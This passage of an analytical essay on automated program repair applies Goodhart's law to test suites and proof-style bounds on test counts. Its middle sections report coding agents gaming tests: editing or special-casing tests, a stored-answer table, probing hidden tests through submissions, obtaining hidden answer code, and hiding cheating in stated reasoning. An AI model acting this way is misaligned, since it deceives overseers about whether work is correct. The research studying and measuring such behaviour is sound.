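It isn't clear how much isolation would achieve by itself. The GenProg reruns changed the harness and the tests together, and Qi and colleagues don't report how many of the 167 implausible php patches were crashes and how many were false exits. The case for isolation therefore rests on its mechanism, which is simple enough to be fairly convincing, rather than on a measured reduction in wrong patches.

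### Is isolation a third remedy?

In the odds calculation, a remedy can change only the mix of candidate patches or the shares of correct and wrong candidates that pass. Forbidding edits to the test files changes the mix, so it restricts the search. Restoring the original test files before the final run blocks the same cheat, but it strengthens the oracle because it leaves the candidates alone and makes patch D fail. Running the judging code separately also strengthens the oracle, since it changes which patches pass without ruling out any edit.

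Wu and colleagues' scheme for recording evidence about a patch has separate entries for which behaviours the tests cover, where the expected answers come from, and execution integrity, meaning what actually ran and how the harness recorded it. They warn that strength in one entry doesn't automatically make up for weakness in another. They also recommend keeping each test's name, result and log, so that a reader can tell a skipped test or a parser error from a genuine pass.

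For someone running a repair tool, listing isolation as a separate entry seems more useful. A team that treats isolation as part of strengthening the tests may write many new assertions and still run them in a harness that the patch can control. Isolation is better understood as a condition that the other measures depend on, even though the formula counts its effect under one factor or the other.

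A patch may still be able to raise its score without improving the program when the tests run in a separate process. SWE-bench's parser reads a text log, and Yu and colleagues found that stray messages in the log could make it parse results incorrectly. If the patched program can write to the same log, it could in principle print a line that looks like a passing test. A random search would rarely produce such a line, but a patch author who had read the parser's code could write one deliberately.

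## What changes when the author of the patch knows how it will be graded?

A coding agent can often read the tests, and sometimes the scripts that run them, before it writes a patch, whereas GenProg receives only a score for each candidate. This difference matters because adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that knows the regulator's metric and has a different goal.

### Why genetic search is adversarial only by analogy

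Genetic search can produce patches that look like cheating. Gabor and colleagues recall a case that Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, described in 2013. GenProg was working on a program to sort lists, and its solution returned an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order.

A person who submitted the empty-list patch would probably be cheating, but GenProg was only keeping the variants that scored well. Manheim and Garrabrant list evolutionary selection in a footnote among several ways to apply selection pressure. On that reading, the search is part of the regulator, and there is no second party whose goal could differ from the regulator's. The empty list is then an extremal case, because the search reached a program so unusual that having its output in order no longer meant the list had been properly sorted.

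Taking the analogy literally can also lead to the wrong remedy. Hiding the tests can stop an author from writing code to fit them, but a genetic search never reads the tests, and it needs their results to choose between candidate patches.

### How training adds the grade to the goal

A language model fits the definition better if its developers trained it on test results. In this kind of training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts many coding tasks, software runs the tests, and the developers' algorithm adjusts the model to make passing attempts more likely. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect describes something similar:

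agent's goal after the incentive = agent's goal before + regulator's metric

Whether language models have goals in the full sense is disputed, but here a goal only needs to be a stable tendency to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The paper isn't about coding agents, so applying the formula to them is an inference.

Suppose passing the tests is worth 1 to an agent, and its earlier training left it with a mild preference for honest work, worth 0.3. A correct patch that passes is then worth 1.3, a patch that passes by special-casing the tests is worth 1, and an honest report of failure is worth 0.3. Because the test score can't exceed 100%, the value of passing never favours a special case over a correct patch. The agent will therefore fix the bug unless it can't, or unless the fix takes more effort than its preference for honesty is worth. In those cases it will write a special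 case. It would admit failure instead only if honesty were worth more than 1 to it.

A trained agent could produce either form of the cobra effect. Writing patch D, which changes the expected answer for 1900, would change a cause of the metric that the regulator assumed was fixed, while writing patch A would only select harder on the metric.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports such training on four openly available models, using an evaluator that a submission could manipulate. The pass rate on this evaluator rose well above the rate on a stricter one used only for auditing. When the instructions described and prohibited the possible manipulations, the models still learned to cheat, but they learned later and cheated less.

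### Tasks that no honest patch can pass

If the calculation above is roughly right, cheating should be most common where an honest pass is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, by changing the tests to contradict the written task descriptions.

In the one-off version, one expected answer is wrong, as if the leap-year suite expected true for 1900. In the conflicting version, the original test remains and a second one contradicts it, so the same call has to give two different results. Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks. The agents could read and edit the tests but were instructed not to change them and to give the description priority over them, so any pass counts as cheating.

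On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, *ImpossibleBench* reports cheating rates of 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. The rates varied greatly with the conditions, as the results for GPT-5 and o3 show.

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | 76% | 39% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, with an option to stop and call for a person | 9% | 12% |
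| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues used them for the main LiveCodeBench results and an adapted version for SWE-bench, so careless wording does not explain the SWE-bench rates in the first two rows. With looser wording on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate rose from 54% to 66%, and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

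The models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code. The pattern doesn't contradict the calculation, because every task in the benchmark was impossible, whatever its original difficulty.

Gabor and colleagues' benchmark EvilGenie, which contains 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, allows a comparison with solvable tasks. The tests for the nine problems they call ambiguous reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving each agent ten minutes per problem and free access to a folder that held most of the tests.

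| Solutions | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special cases for the tests, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed test files, 145 clear problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial shortcuts, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Special cases for the tests, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Partial shortcuts, 9 ambiguous problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A partial shortcut handles some inputs properly and guesses the rest, for example by always answering 0 for large numbers. Gabor and colleagues don't count partial shortcuts as outright cheating. They also excluded five clear problems from the "changed" row because Gemini had already solved them when it deleted the test script.

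Special-casing was rare on clear problems and common on ambiguous ones, as the calculation predicts. But there were only nine problems, and on some of them an agent could hardly pass any other way. All these models are more than a year old. Gabor and colleagues also ran newer ones, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the same setup and found no significant trend over time across all developers. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, though they can't rule out that the cheating has only moved to harder problems.

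### What would show intent?

A pass on an impossible task shows that the patch contradicts the description, but it doesn't show why. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the cheating cases in *ImpossibleBench* consist of correcting a wrong test. This breaks an explicit instruction, but a coworker might be grateful for it.

In one task, Opus 4.1 had to make Django stop relying on two outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer one of them. The model wrote code that preferred the outdated name and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented this justification or misunderstood the task.

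The conflicting tests are better evidence, because no reading of the description allows the same call to have two different results. Code that passes both must respond to something about the tests themselves. GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when told to look for flawed tests, so it could evidently recognise the conflict, and its passes under looser instructions probably weren't all oversights. One of the looser versions told the agent to pass all the tests, so passing was partly obedience. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated on more than 85% of tasks under a version without that instruction.

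An agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence, because two of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained hid or disguised nearly all of their confirmed cheating when they reasoned. When the researchers questioned one model directly, it still recognised the methods as cheating but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

A more direct experiment would give the same model the same task under three conditions. The model would see the tests that decide the result in the first, no tests in the second, and the same tests as in the first in the third, but with notice that different, unseen tests will decide. The model should misunderstand the description about as often in the first condition as in the third, since it has the same information about the program in both. Special cases that appear in the first condition but not in the third would show that the model wrote them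 to pass the grading tests. None of the three benchmarks makes this comparison.

### Most failures on hidden tests look like ordinary mistakes

Without such a comparison, it is easy to mistake any failure on hidden tests for cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs range from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines in the reference version to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests of single features, and held-out tests combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query.

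Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing the intended task. Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on average on the held-out tests, depending on which of three search strategies guided its repeated attempts. Weaker models had larger gaps. The gap also grew with the size of the program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length.

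Zhao and colleagues rarely found deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs, so their inspection doesn't support their general description of a positive gap as the agent gaming the tests. Far more often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created, a failure they say was not deliberate.

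Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a well-known public test suite rather than SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. The public suite contains only valid programs, so this gap could appear without the model or its supervisors intending it.

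The clearest exploit in SpecBench involved both an author and a selection process. Codex was asked to write a C compiler and wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The program that managed the run kept the table because it selected whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. Codex had fitted the table to the tests, but the program that selected it, like GenProg, was not an adversary.

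### Adding visible tests

The usual response to a bad patch is to add a test that catches it. The survival formula, (1 − e)^n, assumes that the patch doesn't depend on the tests. An author who sees all n tests and writes a special case for each is certain to pass, however large n is.

Adding visible tests makes special-casing more laborious. With three leap-year tests, one extra condition is enough to pass, and it is shorter than the correct rule. With fifty well-chosen years, the rule is much shorter than a list of exceptions, and a human contractor would probably just write the rule. The extra work may not deter a coding agent much, as the 2,900-line table suggests.

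Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features and left the held-out tests unchanged. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, because the new tests revealed a problem the agent could fix. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely moved, which suggests that the agents found those combinations hard whether or not they could see tests for them. Visible tests seem to help most when an author could write the right program but lacks information about it, which is a different problem from an author who only wants to pass.

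### Keeping the tests secret

Garrabrant illustrates secrecy as a defence with an employer that doesn't tell employees which metrics it uses to evaluate them. He doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary.

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from coding agents on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, and the cheating rate fell almost to zero. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because the agents had learned something from the tests about what the program should do.

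In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Across all problems, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these involved cheating, three were partial shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. No solution with special cases for the tests passed all the hidden tests on a clear problem. But three of Claude's partial shortcuts did, because the hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Hiding tests prevents an author from fitting a patch to them, but it doesn't fill gaps in what they cover. It also gives little protection when the tests are easy to guess, such as a test for the year 1900 in a leap-year suite.

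Secret tests can leak through their verdicts as well as their content, so both must stay hidden. Patch B has about an 8% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Suppose an author submits ten similar patches in turn, each wrong for a different one of the 400 years, and learns each time whether the hidden suite accepted the patch. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. Even an honest author could get a wrong patch accepted this way by continuing to try. If the verdict also includes which test failed, each attempt reveals more.

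METR (2026), which measures the capabilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In some cases, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden code that set out the expected answer.

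METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

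The evaluation suggests that secrecy can fail against an adversary far less capable than the one Garrabrant had in mind. METR meant to keep its tests hidden, but the model obtained information about them through a channel that the evaluation itself provided. How long tests stay secret therefore depends on the test environment as well as on the patch's author.

Stopping the leaks that evaluators notice may not be enough. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, since this suggests OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

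### Limiting edits and access

When a patch's author knows how it will be graded, a restriction works if it removes the method the author would have used to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models on conflicting SWE-bench tasks was editing the tests. Making the tests read-only and restoring the originals before scoring was therefore particularly effective against Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests entirely lowered agents' performance, and read-only access avoided most of that loss.

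The same restriction, making the tests read-only, does less against GPT-5 and o3. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds, only one of which involved editing the tests, and each kind made up more than 14% of these models' cheating. The other three kinds, which read-only tests don't prevent, therefore made up more than 42%. Even more cheating could remain, because an agent that can't edit the tests may try another method.

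GenProg found by trial and error that early returns get around a ban on deletions, whereas an author who can read the rules can look for such gaps directly. For instance, Liu's rule against unfamiliar numbers stops a search from producing patch A, but an author who knew the rule could express the same special case another way. A list of forbidden edits is therefore likely to become less useful once such an author knows its contents, much as a test suite does.

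The option to stop and call for a person gives the agent another way to finish the task, without blocking any method of cheating. In the earlier calculation, this amounts to raising the value of an honest report of failure. For GPT-5 and o3, the option removed more than three-quarters of the cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, with a fairly small drop in performance on solvable ones. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1, for which read-only tests worked well, so neither measure is a safe choice without knowing which model will write the patch.

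A reviewer can also catch methods of cheating that no rule covers. Language-model reviewers detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65% on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, where the code spans many files. The Django patch passed review with an explanation about backward compatibility that was plausible in general but wrong for that task.

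## Why does neither remedy alone make a passing patch a correct one?

Read-only tests, hidden tests and reviewers all let through some wrong patches written by coding agents, just as forbidden edits and larger test suites did with older tools. Better engineering would prevent some of these failures, but others would remain because a tool returns a patch only if its search finds the patch and the patch passes the tests, and each remedy tightens just one of these conditions.

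### Allowed, accepted and correct

Possible patches can belong to three overlapping sets. Allowed patches are those the tool can produce, accepted patches are those that pass its checks, and correct patches give the intended behaviour on every input. The programmer receives only patches that are both allowed and accepted, so all of them are correct only if no incorrect patch belongs to both sets.

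Restricting the search shrinks the allowed set but does not change the accepted set. For example, banning comparisons between the input and a literal year removes patch A from the leap-year search, but patch B remains and still passes the three original tests.

Strengthening the oracle shrinks the set of accepted patches. Suppose someone tests the leap-year function on all 400 years from 1601 to 2000. Patches A and B both fail these tests. But patch F, whose author misremembers 400 as 1000, adds `and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 1000 == 0)`. It is right for every year tested but wrong for 2400, which the suite doesn't include.

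Neither remedy can produce a correct patch if the tool is unable to write one. Suppose the tool may add only one condition, which must test divisibility by 100 or by 400. The search space then contains patch B but not patch C. A test for 2000 rejects B and leaves the tool with no patch to return. That is better than returning B, but the function is still broken, and adding more tests won't fix it. Long and Rinard likewise report 45 bugs with no correct patch in any of 16 search spaces.

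### How many tests a fixed list of candidates needs

The sets show that wrong patches can remain, but not how many tests would remove the bad ones. The survival formula gives the chance that one particular wrong patch passes n random tests. A repair tool returns whichever candidate survives, so we need the chance that at least one bad candidate survives. Learning theory, the mathematical study of generalising from examples, has a standard result about this.

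1. Fix a list of N candidates before anyone draws the tests. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on at least a share e of inputs.
2. A bad candidate passes n independent random tests with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is no more than exp(−e × n).
3. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The list holds at most N bad candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is at most N × exp(−e × n).
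4. Require this to be no more than some small number d, and solve for n:

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/d)) ÷ e

With that many tests, the probability that the suite rejects every bad candidate is at least 1 − d. Ngo's *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (2011) credits the theorem to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on learning. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer and three colleagues used it to give a mathematical justification for preferring simpler explanations.

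The table takes e as 0.0025, which is patch B's error rate over 400 years, and d as 0.05.

| Candidates fixed in advance | Random tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,200 |
| 100 | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 4,900 |
| 1,000,000 | about 6,700 |
| Every patch 1,000 bits long | about 278,000 |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text, or two to three lines of code. The formula counts all 2^1000 patches of that length, most of which are gibberish.

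The 95% is the chance of drawing a test suite that catches every bad candidate on the list, not the proportion of accepted patches that are correct.

Rearranging the formula gives an upper limit on the accepted patch's error rate for a suite of a given size. With 10,000 candidates and 100 random tests, the patch is, with 95% confidence, wrong on less than about 12% of inputs. With ten tests, the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee. The student programs that Smith and colleagues studied had suites of six to ten tests.

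In this formula, the two remedies can substitute for each other. Cutting the list from 10,000 candidates to 100 removes 99% of them but reduces the number of tests needed by only about 1,800, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Limiting the length of a patch has a far larger effect, since the logarithm grows in proportion to length. Going from 1,000-bit to 100-bit patches reduces the number of tests by about 250,000. *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) supports preferring the smaller class only when the learner can find something that fits the data in either class. If a restriction removes every passing patch, the guarantee has no patch to apply to.

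This exchange works for regressional error, which comes from luck in drawing the tests. That is an inference from the definitions, since the theorem is much older than the four variants of Goodhart's law.

### A short patch is not safer because it is short

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that simplicity, in the kind of justification the table relies on, is a property of the class of hypotheses, not of the individual hypothesis. A list of 100 long, complicated patches gives the same guarantee as a list of 100 short ones, provided someone fixed the list before drawing the tests. The table therefore doesn't show that tools should trust a patch because it is short.

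A preference for short patches can still come with a guarantee if the tool sets it before the tests are drawn. The tool can do this by giving each candidate a weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The argument then holds with ln(1/weight) in place of ln N. Down-ranking a patch is therefore a milder form of removing it, because the patch can still get the guarantee but needs more tests. A candidate with a weight of 1 in 100 gets the same guarantee as a member of a list of 100, and one with a weight of 1 in a million needs about 6,700 tests for that guarantee.

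The list of candidate patches has to be fixed before the tests are chosen, which is a problem for tools that copy material from the tests. If a tool copies a year from the suite into a condition, the list has to include a patch for every year it might have copied, not only the one it did, because it would have copied a different year from a different suite. If the tests come from 400 years and the tool may copy ten of them, there are up to 400^10 such patches, and about 25,000 random tests are enough for a list of that size.

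Counting patches can also make a search space look worse than it is, because many patches behave alike. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues extended the result to infinite classes by measuring how varied their behaviour is. The dimension in the title is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of true and false. The class of conditions of the form "the number lies between these two limits" is infinite, but its dimension is only 2, because no such condition can include the smallest and largest of three numbers and leave out the middle one. With the same e and d as before, a formula by Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, gives about 14,700 tests for this class, far fewer than for two lines of unrestricted code.

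### An author who has read every test

Shawe-Taylor and colleagues point out that the bound for a finite list holds however the learner chooses from it. In program repair, it therefore covers an author who has read the tests and wants to cheat. If a suite of 4,900 random tests has rejected every bad candidate on a list of 10,000, the contractor who writes for the tests has no bad candidate left to choose.

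The guarantee depends on the author keeping to the list. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues explain that a learner free to choose any function can match a finite sample of any size, with no limit on how inaccurate it is elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* gives the example of a table that stores every answer in the sample and returns an arbitrary answer for anything else. It fits the sample perfectly, but nobody would expect it to predict new cases.

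Codex's 2,900-line table of stored compiler answers was a patch of this kind. At forty characters a line, it would hold about 930,000 bits. The formula requires over 250 million tests for a class containing every program of that length. A length limit set before anyone writes the tests would leave much less room for stored answers. But it might also exclude the real compiler, since Codex's was longer than the table.

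Other conditions are harder to meet in practice. The formula measures error only on inputs from the same source as the tests. Patch F would pass any number of tests drawn from the years 1601 to 2000, because it makes no errors in that range. Programmers also choose most tests by hand, and the formula gives no guarantee for a hand-picked suite, however large.

The tests must also report their results correctly. Patch E ends the process with a success code. If the harness treats that code as a pass, Patch E is certain to pass, so step 2 of the derivation fails for it.

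Finally, the formula never reaches zero error. Catching every candidate that is wrong on one input in a million takes about 12 million random tests for a list of 10,000 candidates. A single wrong input can do serious harm, as when removing an overflow check reopened a security hole in libtiff. Testing every input would remove this doubt but is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

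### When the new tests guide the repair

A team can use extra tests to judge finished patches, or it can let the repair tool use them while it searches. Using them during the search gives the tool more information, which is why extra tests helped Angelix find more correct patches. But the tool then selects patches using the extra tests, so they become the new proxy and no longer provide independent evidence about the patch.

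*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another, using the same language model, wrote a test from the issue description and the old code. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the developers' own tests, which neither system had seen.

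When a patch failed its generated test, a refinement loop gave the model the test, the code and the logs of both runs, and the model rewrote whichever it judged to be at fault, the code or the test. The loop kept a new pair of code and test if it scored higher on a reward with three equal parts: the test fails on the old code, it passes on the new code, and it covers the changed lines. The loop stopped once the test failed before the patch and passed after it, or after 15 rounds.

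| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches newly accepted after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All accepted patches | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Refinement did not change the patches that had already passed, but it added 22 accepted patches to each model's total, most of them wrong. This raised the overall failure rates from 21.8% to 25.5% for one model and from 33.0% to 35.9% for the other. The added patches came from tasks on which the first patch had clashed with its test. These tasks were probably harder, so the comparison does not show that refinement makes a given patch worse. Wu and colleagues also caution that the result concerns one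 refinement loop and does not show that all repair guided by tests does harm.

Of Claude's eight patches that passed the developers' tests after refinement, one had already passed them before. Two patches outside those eight had passed before refinement but failed afterward, so the net gain was five correct patches. In those two cases, the loop seems to have made a correct patch incorrect to satisfy a faulty or overly narrow test. A test used only to judge finished patches would have wrongly rejected the two patches but left them unchanged.

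One of their examples shows how a patch can fit a generated test too closely. Django's administration pages wrongly displayed certain stored values as Python text instead of JSON, a standard data format. The generated test checked one simple value. The refined patch converts values to JSON but shows the empty-field placeholder whenever the conversion fails. The developers' test includes a value with no valid JSON form and expects it to appear as Python text, so the patch fails that test.

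Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test and giving the model only a pass or fail result. With Claude, 18 patches were newly accepted, and 13 of them failed the withheld tests. When they also removed the other diagnostic information, 14 were newly accepted and 8 of those failed. Fewer patches passed the generated tests, and slightly fewer were correct. A pass or fail result repeated over several rounds is still feedback, as it was for the author who submits ten similar patches to a hidden suite.

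Even the right tests for an issue don't guarantee a correct patch when the tool has access to them. In another experiment, the loop used the developers' own tests for the issue, and 13 of the 223 passing patches from Claude and 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o broke other behaviour that the project's existing tests cover.

Ahmed and colleagues did not separate failures caused by a bad patch from those caused by a bad test. The loop could also rewrite the test, and did in four of Claude's 22 newly accepted cases and six of GPT-4o's.

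The same problem arises over a longer period when developers train models on test results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that agents trained this way found ways around the tests, such as retrieving the published fix. In one model's training data, attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so rewarding passes would tend to encourage retrieval. After the team filtered out faulty tasks and began monitoring how agents got their results, the rate of tasks resolved through such shortcuts on three benchmarks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate resolved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

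For a fixed list of patches and enough representative tests that report results accurately, the finite-class bound holds however capable the patches' author is. The Qwen Team's conclusion that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable is therefore too strong as a universal claim. It is much more plausible as a description of practice, because a coding agent can write almost anything and the tests for a typical issue are few and hand-picked.

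### Could one remedy ever be enough?

Relying on the oracle alone works best with a complete and correct formal specification, which states mathematically what the program must do for every input. A checker accepts a patch only with a proof that the patched program satisfies the specification. If the patch can't interfere with the checker, the proxy matches the goal, so none of the four variants of Goodhart's law can occur and the search needs no restriction.

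A complete specification is hard to write. GenProg's patch to a sorting program made it return an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order. A better specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This rules out the empty list but still allows a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one. A list of twenty items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so if speed matters, the specification must also include a limit on running time.

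Someone also has to know the intended behaviour and write it down correctly. For the leap-year function, the full specification is the 400-year rule, which is patch C in another notation, so anyone who could write the specification could have written the patch. Sorting is different, because it is easier to state what a sorted list is than to write a fast program that produces one. Formal specifications therefore help most when a task is easier to describe than to carry out.

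Lyu, Ray and colleagues noted in *Automatic Programming* (2024) that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications, and that large systems usually have no formal description of what they should do. The Qwen Team adds that people often can't state everything they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Even with a perfect specification, the tool has nothing to return if its search space contains no correct patch.

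The opposite case is a search space in which every plausible patch is correct. Long and Rinard found three php bugs with such a search space, so any patch the tool returned for them would be correct even without further tests.

Whether a passing patch must be correct depends on both the search space and the tests. If a tool can produce only patches A, B and C, the five leap-year tests (2023, 2024, 1900, 2000 and 2100) are sufficient, because A and B each fail one of them. If the tool can also change the 4 in the original function to another number, they are no longer sufficient, because patch G, `year % 8 == 0`, passes all five. G is a smaller change than the correct patch, but it is wrong for 49 of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000, including 1924, which was a leap year but is not divisible by 8. Testing thirty random years from that range would expose the error about 98% of the time.

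It is also hard to know in advance that every plausible patch in a search space is correct. Long and Rinard could identify their three php bugs because they had the developers' fixes and could examine the plausible patches. A programmer with an unfixed bug doesn't have a developer's fix to compare against, and would have to judge each plausible patch by some means other than the tests, which requires a stronger oracle.

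### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. No checker can therefore decide, for every program, whether it is a correct leap-year function.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is a correct leap-year function. Any program can be put inside a leap-year function that runs it first, ignores its output and then returns the right answer. This function is correct exactly when the program inside it finishes. An algorithm that could check every leap-year function could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

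*The Verification Horizon* cites the theorem in a footnote as independent support for the view that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. The theorem supports a narrow version of that view. A checker that has to handle every possible program must sometimes accept a wrong one, reject a correct one or fail to give an answer. A cautious team would choose a checker that rejects any patch it can't prove correct, and would lose some correct patches as a result.

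The theorem does not explain why patches overfit. The leap-year patches A, B and C all finish at once, and anyone who knows the rule can easily tell which one is correct. A and B passed because the suite had only three tests. The theorem also does not establish whether a checker becomes less reliable when a tool selects against it, or how often a practical checker will fail. In most repair work, the difficulty comes earlier, because nobody has written down the property that the checker should decide.

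The theorem also does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular patch is correct. Patch C uses only the year's remainders after division by 4, 100 and 400, so its answers repeat every 400 years, as the real rule's answers do. Checking any 400 consecutive years therefore proves it correct for all years. The same check is not a proof for patch F, because its answers repeat only every 1,000 years. A tester therefore has to read the code to know how many years to check.

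## When does using both remedies give defence in depth?

Few patches come with a proof like the one for patch C, so a team usually has to combine checks that can each fail. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one is likely to catch what another misses.

In the leap-year function, a ban on constants copied from the tests removes patch A, and a test for the year 2000 removes patch B. Using both leaves only patch C, which is correct.

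Using both remedies can also help a lot in the search through 10,000 candidates. Either remedy alone cut the number of wrong patches that passed from about 100 to about 10, and 2 correct patches passed with them. If the new tests also reject nine-tenths of the wrong patches that the restriction leaves, about 1 wrong patch remains, and 2 of the 3 accepted patches are correct.

Using both remedies gives defence in depth only if they remove different wrong patches. Suppose each removes 90 of the 100 wrong patches. If both remove the same 90, 10 remain and the second remedy has added nothing. If the tests reject all 10 that got past the restriction, none remain. So two remedies that look equally good when used alone can, when combined, leave anywhere from 17% to 100% of the accepted patches correct.

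### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks miss shares a and b of the wrong patches. A check here can be a test suite, a reviewer or a rule that removes candidates. The share of wrong patches that gets past both is:

joint misses = a × b + r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same patches. Two checks that each miss 20% jointly miss 4% if r is 0, 12% if r is 0.5, and 20% if r is 1.

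A second check also discards some correct patches. If each check keeps 90% of them and the false rejections are independent, the two together keep 81%. If each check also passes 20% of wrong patches, one check multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. Two checks multiply the odds by about 20 if their misses are independent, but by only 6.75 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Above a correlation of about 0.88, two checks give worse odds than one, because the second removes few additional wrong patches and still discards a tenth of the correct ones.

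Two checks' misses can be correlated even if the checks were designed independently, because some wrong patches are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the wrong patches are so obvious that both checks catch them, and each check independently misses 40% of the other half. Each check then misses 20% of all wrong patches, and both miss the same 8%, which is twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall.

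The table starts with 2 correct patches and 100 wrong ones and applies up to four checks. Each check keeps 90% of the correct patches and misses 20% of the wrong ones. In the first case, all the misses are independent. In the second, 5 of the 100 wrong patches pass every check, and the misses among the other 95 are independent.

| Checks | Correct patches left | Wrong left, independent misses | Share correct | Wrong left, 5 always missed | Share correct |
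|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 20 | 8.3% | 20 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.62 | 4 | 28.8% | 7.4 | 18.0% |
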